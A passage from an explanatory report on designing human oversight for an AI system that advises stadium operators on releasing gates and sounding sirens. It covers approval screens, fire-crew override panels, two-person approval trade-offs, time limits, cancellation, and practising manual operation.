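CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, including their own senses. At the gates, that could mean asking a steward. An explanation from the AI system is not independent evidence. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a consistently biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

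The screen should also describe the effect of a command. In 31 of the agent incidents, users had approved prompts that did not give them enough information, often because the prompt showed a command without its consequences. "Release latch group B" is less useful than "About 900 people will reach platform 2, where a train is due in two minutes". Approvals that are reasonable individually can also be dangerous together, such as approvals to open one gate after another onto the same platform. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

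Other alarms compete for the operator's attention. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a simulated chemical-plant control room with 92 participants, mostly engineering students. Filtering out less important alarms significantly reduced errors during a flood of alarms, but made no significant difference in two calmer scenarios. The stadium could likewise hold back routine messages while an operator is deciding about the gates.

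#### A panel that settles who is in charge

A separate panel makes the operator leave the AI system's screen and select the gates by hand. It can also make clear who has authority. The stadium could fit an evacuation panel at the fire crews' entrance, behind a cover that only they can unlock, with a switch for each stand. Once a fire officer turned it on, its switches would override the control room's choice of evacuation messages. But the crew might take ten minutes to arrive, so the fire panel still has to give the first warning automatically.

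#### Two people

Hawaii's emergency agency began requiring two people to approve each alert after its false missile warning. If each person independently catches 90% of errors, together they miss 1%, and wrong approvals in the busy system fall from 18 a year to about two. But if the second person simply agrees with the first in half of cases, about ten a year remain.

Requiring two approvals also increases the number of wrong refusals. If each person independently refuses 5% of correct proposals, together they block almost 10%. On a night shift with one person on duty, no proposal can get a second approval, so all of them are blocked. The owners could let one person sound the siren when a detector has gone off, and require two people when none has.

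The second person should not have a stake in the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval. Reviewers should also be separate from anyone who benefits from a refusal. For example, an event manager who would have to refund 40,000 tickets is a poor choice to confirm an evacuation.

#### Time limits and cancellation

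A time limit on approval needs a default outcome that suits the hazard if nobody responds. If a single detector goes off, the fire panel could give staff a minute to investigate and then sound the siren unless they had cancelled it. A proposal to open the gates because of crowding should expire with the gates still shut, since the crowd count behind it will be out of date. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports conflicting studies on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, so the safest choice is probably the longest limit the hazard allows.

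Cancellation is more useful for the siren than for the gates. One person should be able to silence a false alarm and play a prepared correction straight away. Shutting the gates on a moving crowd could injure people, so cancelling a release means having stewards hold back people who have not reached the gates and asking the signaller to stop or slow approaching trains.

### Keeping the skill to act without AI

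An operator who refuses the AI system's advice has to know what to do instead. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

Many industrial sites are unsure whether they could cope without their central control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% said they could fully sustain critical operations by hand beyond 48 hours, while 34% thought they could partly do so and 40% were unsure. The 15% figure also appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, according to The IT Nerd (2026).

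Senior managers were much more confident. All the security chiefs in a smaller sample expected their plant to keep running if its office IT were completely compromised, and 62% were counting on temporary manual control. But managers reported that only 58% of their exercises required plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to operate the equipment.

The survey was about cyber incidents rather than AI failures, and a stadium rarely needs to run manually for two days. Its owners could still be among the 40% who don't know. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that SANS recommends testing the plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode. SANS also recommends recording which people the site depends on, since 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their incident response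 or put it at serious risk.

At one match in six, the stadium could hide the AI system's warnings from its operators and put extra stewards on the stairs. A supervisor would keep watching the warnings and step in if the operators missed something dangerous. Each operator should also practise in an empty stadium at least twice a season, releasing the gates, sounding the siren and calling the signaller. New operators should learn these tasks before they start using the AI system, so that they can compare its advice with their own judgement.
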